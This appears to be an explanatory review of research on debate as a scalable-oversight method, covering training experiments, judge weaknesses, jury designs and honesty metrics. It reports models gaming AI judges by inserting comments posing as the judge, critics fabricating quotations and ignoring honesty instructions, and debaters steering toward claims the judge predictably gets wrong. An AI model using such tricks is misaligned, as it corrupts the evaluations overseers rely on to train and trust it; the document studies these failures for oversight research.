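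The results come from one training run per method, and Wells and colleagues put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the method without a critic. They say they can't yet claim that one method is better. With a stronger judge, which could recognise nearly all correct solutions at the start, the methods gave similar results.

### A larger experiment and a limited critic

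*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a larger model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts and the critic's was the rest, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

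| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer, no judge | 77.3% |

The critic raised accuracy by about two points, closing 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy and the judge's performance held up for much longer. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on tasks without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

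Without a critic, the model learned crude tricks. It inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of cases before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear when a critic took part.

Part of the stability may come from slower training, whose effect Kenton and colleagues did not test separately. For debate, they reduced the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A fairer comparison would train the solver the same amount in both methods and then check whether the judge had become less accurate.

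Debate also worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long comments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer comments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but risked leaving too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

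Telling the critic to be honest did not help. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only important faults, but by the end of training it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against the solution. The reward had overridden the instructions. This also happened when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and training soon taught it to solve the problems correctly.

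Another familiar remedy is to show the judge two solutions and reward the better one, much as people compare answers in ordinary training. When the researchers tried this instead of adding a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution.

### What fixed tests miss about debate

In tests on fixed models, Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. They did not try training models, and warned that later replies might still be useful there. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that later replies can help in training. With their usual judge, letting the solver answer the critique made no difference. But when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the solver's reply kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and led to better solutions.

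The exchanges were dishonest. The weak judge's critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The reply still helped, apparently because it drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics. A test on fixed models would not have shown the critic's behaviour, which made the reply necessary, or that the reply helped.

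The fixed tests may also have made critics look more trustworthy than they would be after training. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a solution and earned nothing for persuading the judge to reject it. Where debate worked, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances the more important error to reduce, because they reinforce flawed reasoning in the model being trained, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward. The two training experiments rewarded the critic for every rejection, which gave it no incentive to help the judge accept correct solutions.

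None of the published experiments here used people as judges after debate training. People and AI judges responded differently to debates between models without debate training, so training could teach models to exploit different weaknesses in each. For example, a long critique might impress a person less than it impressed Flash Lite, but the person might be more impressed by something else.

### Mistakes that a debater can seek out

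A judge's average accuracy can be misleading when a debater chooses what the judge decides. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in recursive debates, where the two sides keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the work shows that a dishonest debater could win if the judge predictably makes errors on certain claims.

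Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 of them. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. When there is such a claim, a debater who has learned where the judge's mistakes are can steer the debate towards it every time, even though the judge would still score 99% on a random sample of claims.

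Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. If three judges each make mistakes on 1% of claims, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%. The chance that the debater finds a claim on which the jury fails then drops from 63% to about 3%. If all three judges share the same misconceptions, that chance stays at 63%.

Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges. When most of a jury were copies of one model that held a false belief, neither voting nor adding more copies corrected the error. But their debaters defended fixed statements and could not search for a jury's weak points, so the experiment provides little evidence about the worst case.

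Irving, Christiano and Amodei raised a related worry in 2018. If a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, the honest side may be unable to change the judge's mind, because its argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this concern with human judges by adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known answers.

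Better debaters can't prevent every wrong judgement. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong human judgements in their debates to the honest debater, usually because it chose poor quotations, and training could improve those choices. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts by an AI judge on logic questions, they found that 11 came from the judge's own reasoning. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use that information. Training gives the dishonest debater more chances to exploit such failures by the judge.

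One theoretical response is to design debates that tolerate a limited number of errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It explores letting the debater who challenges a claim change some of the answers behind it, which would make it risky to rest an argument on one mistaken answer. Researchers would still need to measure how often people err on the kinds of questions debaters would choose.

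### Two fairer tests

One proposal is to compare debate with a stronger baseline, open consultancy, in which an untrusted AI chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues credit the idea to a 2024 post by Fabien Roger. To test training, the researcher also has to train the consultant, with the judge's approval as its reward. The consultant is then neither forced to lie half the time nor left with the honest habits it had before training. A debate method has to produce a more accurate model than this one, from the same starting point and with the same judge.

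The two mathematics experiments each included a version without a critic, which comes close to this test. Debate did better in both, but preparation was unequal in one and training was slower in the other. No experiment has made this comparison with people as judges.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy with an untrained model, because its results depend on how honest current models happen to be. Their alternative is their measure of how well a method rewards honesty, the agent score difference:

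agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI defends the true answer, and *p*(false) is the probability when it defends the false one. The table compares four invented judges, treating each probability as the share of arguments the judge accepts.

| Judge | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Agent score difference |
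|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0 |
| Trusting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 86% | 0.59 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.2 | 71% | 1.25 |
| Suspicious | 0.3 | 0.1 | 36% | 1.10 |

The judge who believes everything has higher accuracy than the careful judge but a lower agent score difference. The suspicious judge, who resembles the one facing the hostile critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, has very low accuracy but a high agent score difference.

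The judges' ranking depends on the scale, though. The suspicious judge scores higher than the trusting one because the formula compares ratios. In percentage points, the trusting judge rewards honesty more, with a difference of 40 points compared with 20 for the suspicious judge. When the reward is the share of favourable verdicts, as it was for Kenton and colleagues, the percentage-point difference measures more directly what the model gains by being right.

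In a trial on 100 grade-school math questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used an AI judge and a version of the score based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Debate rewarded honesty most. A consultant the judge could question did worse than a method that ignored the AI's arguments and rewarded it for agreeing with what the judge already believed. A single argument without questions did no better than that method. The researchers suggest that conversation gave the AI more chances to manipulate the judge.

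The agent score difference is much easier to measure than the effect of training, but it relies on a model that lies because the researcher told it to. Such lies may differ from the ones that training would produce. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did no better than chance on wrong programs from their own approval-trained model.
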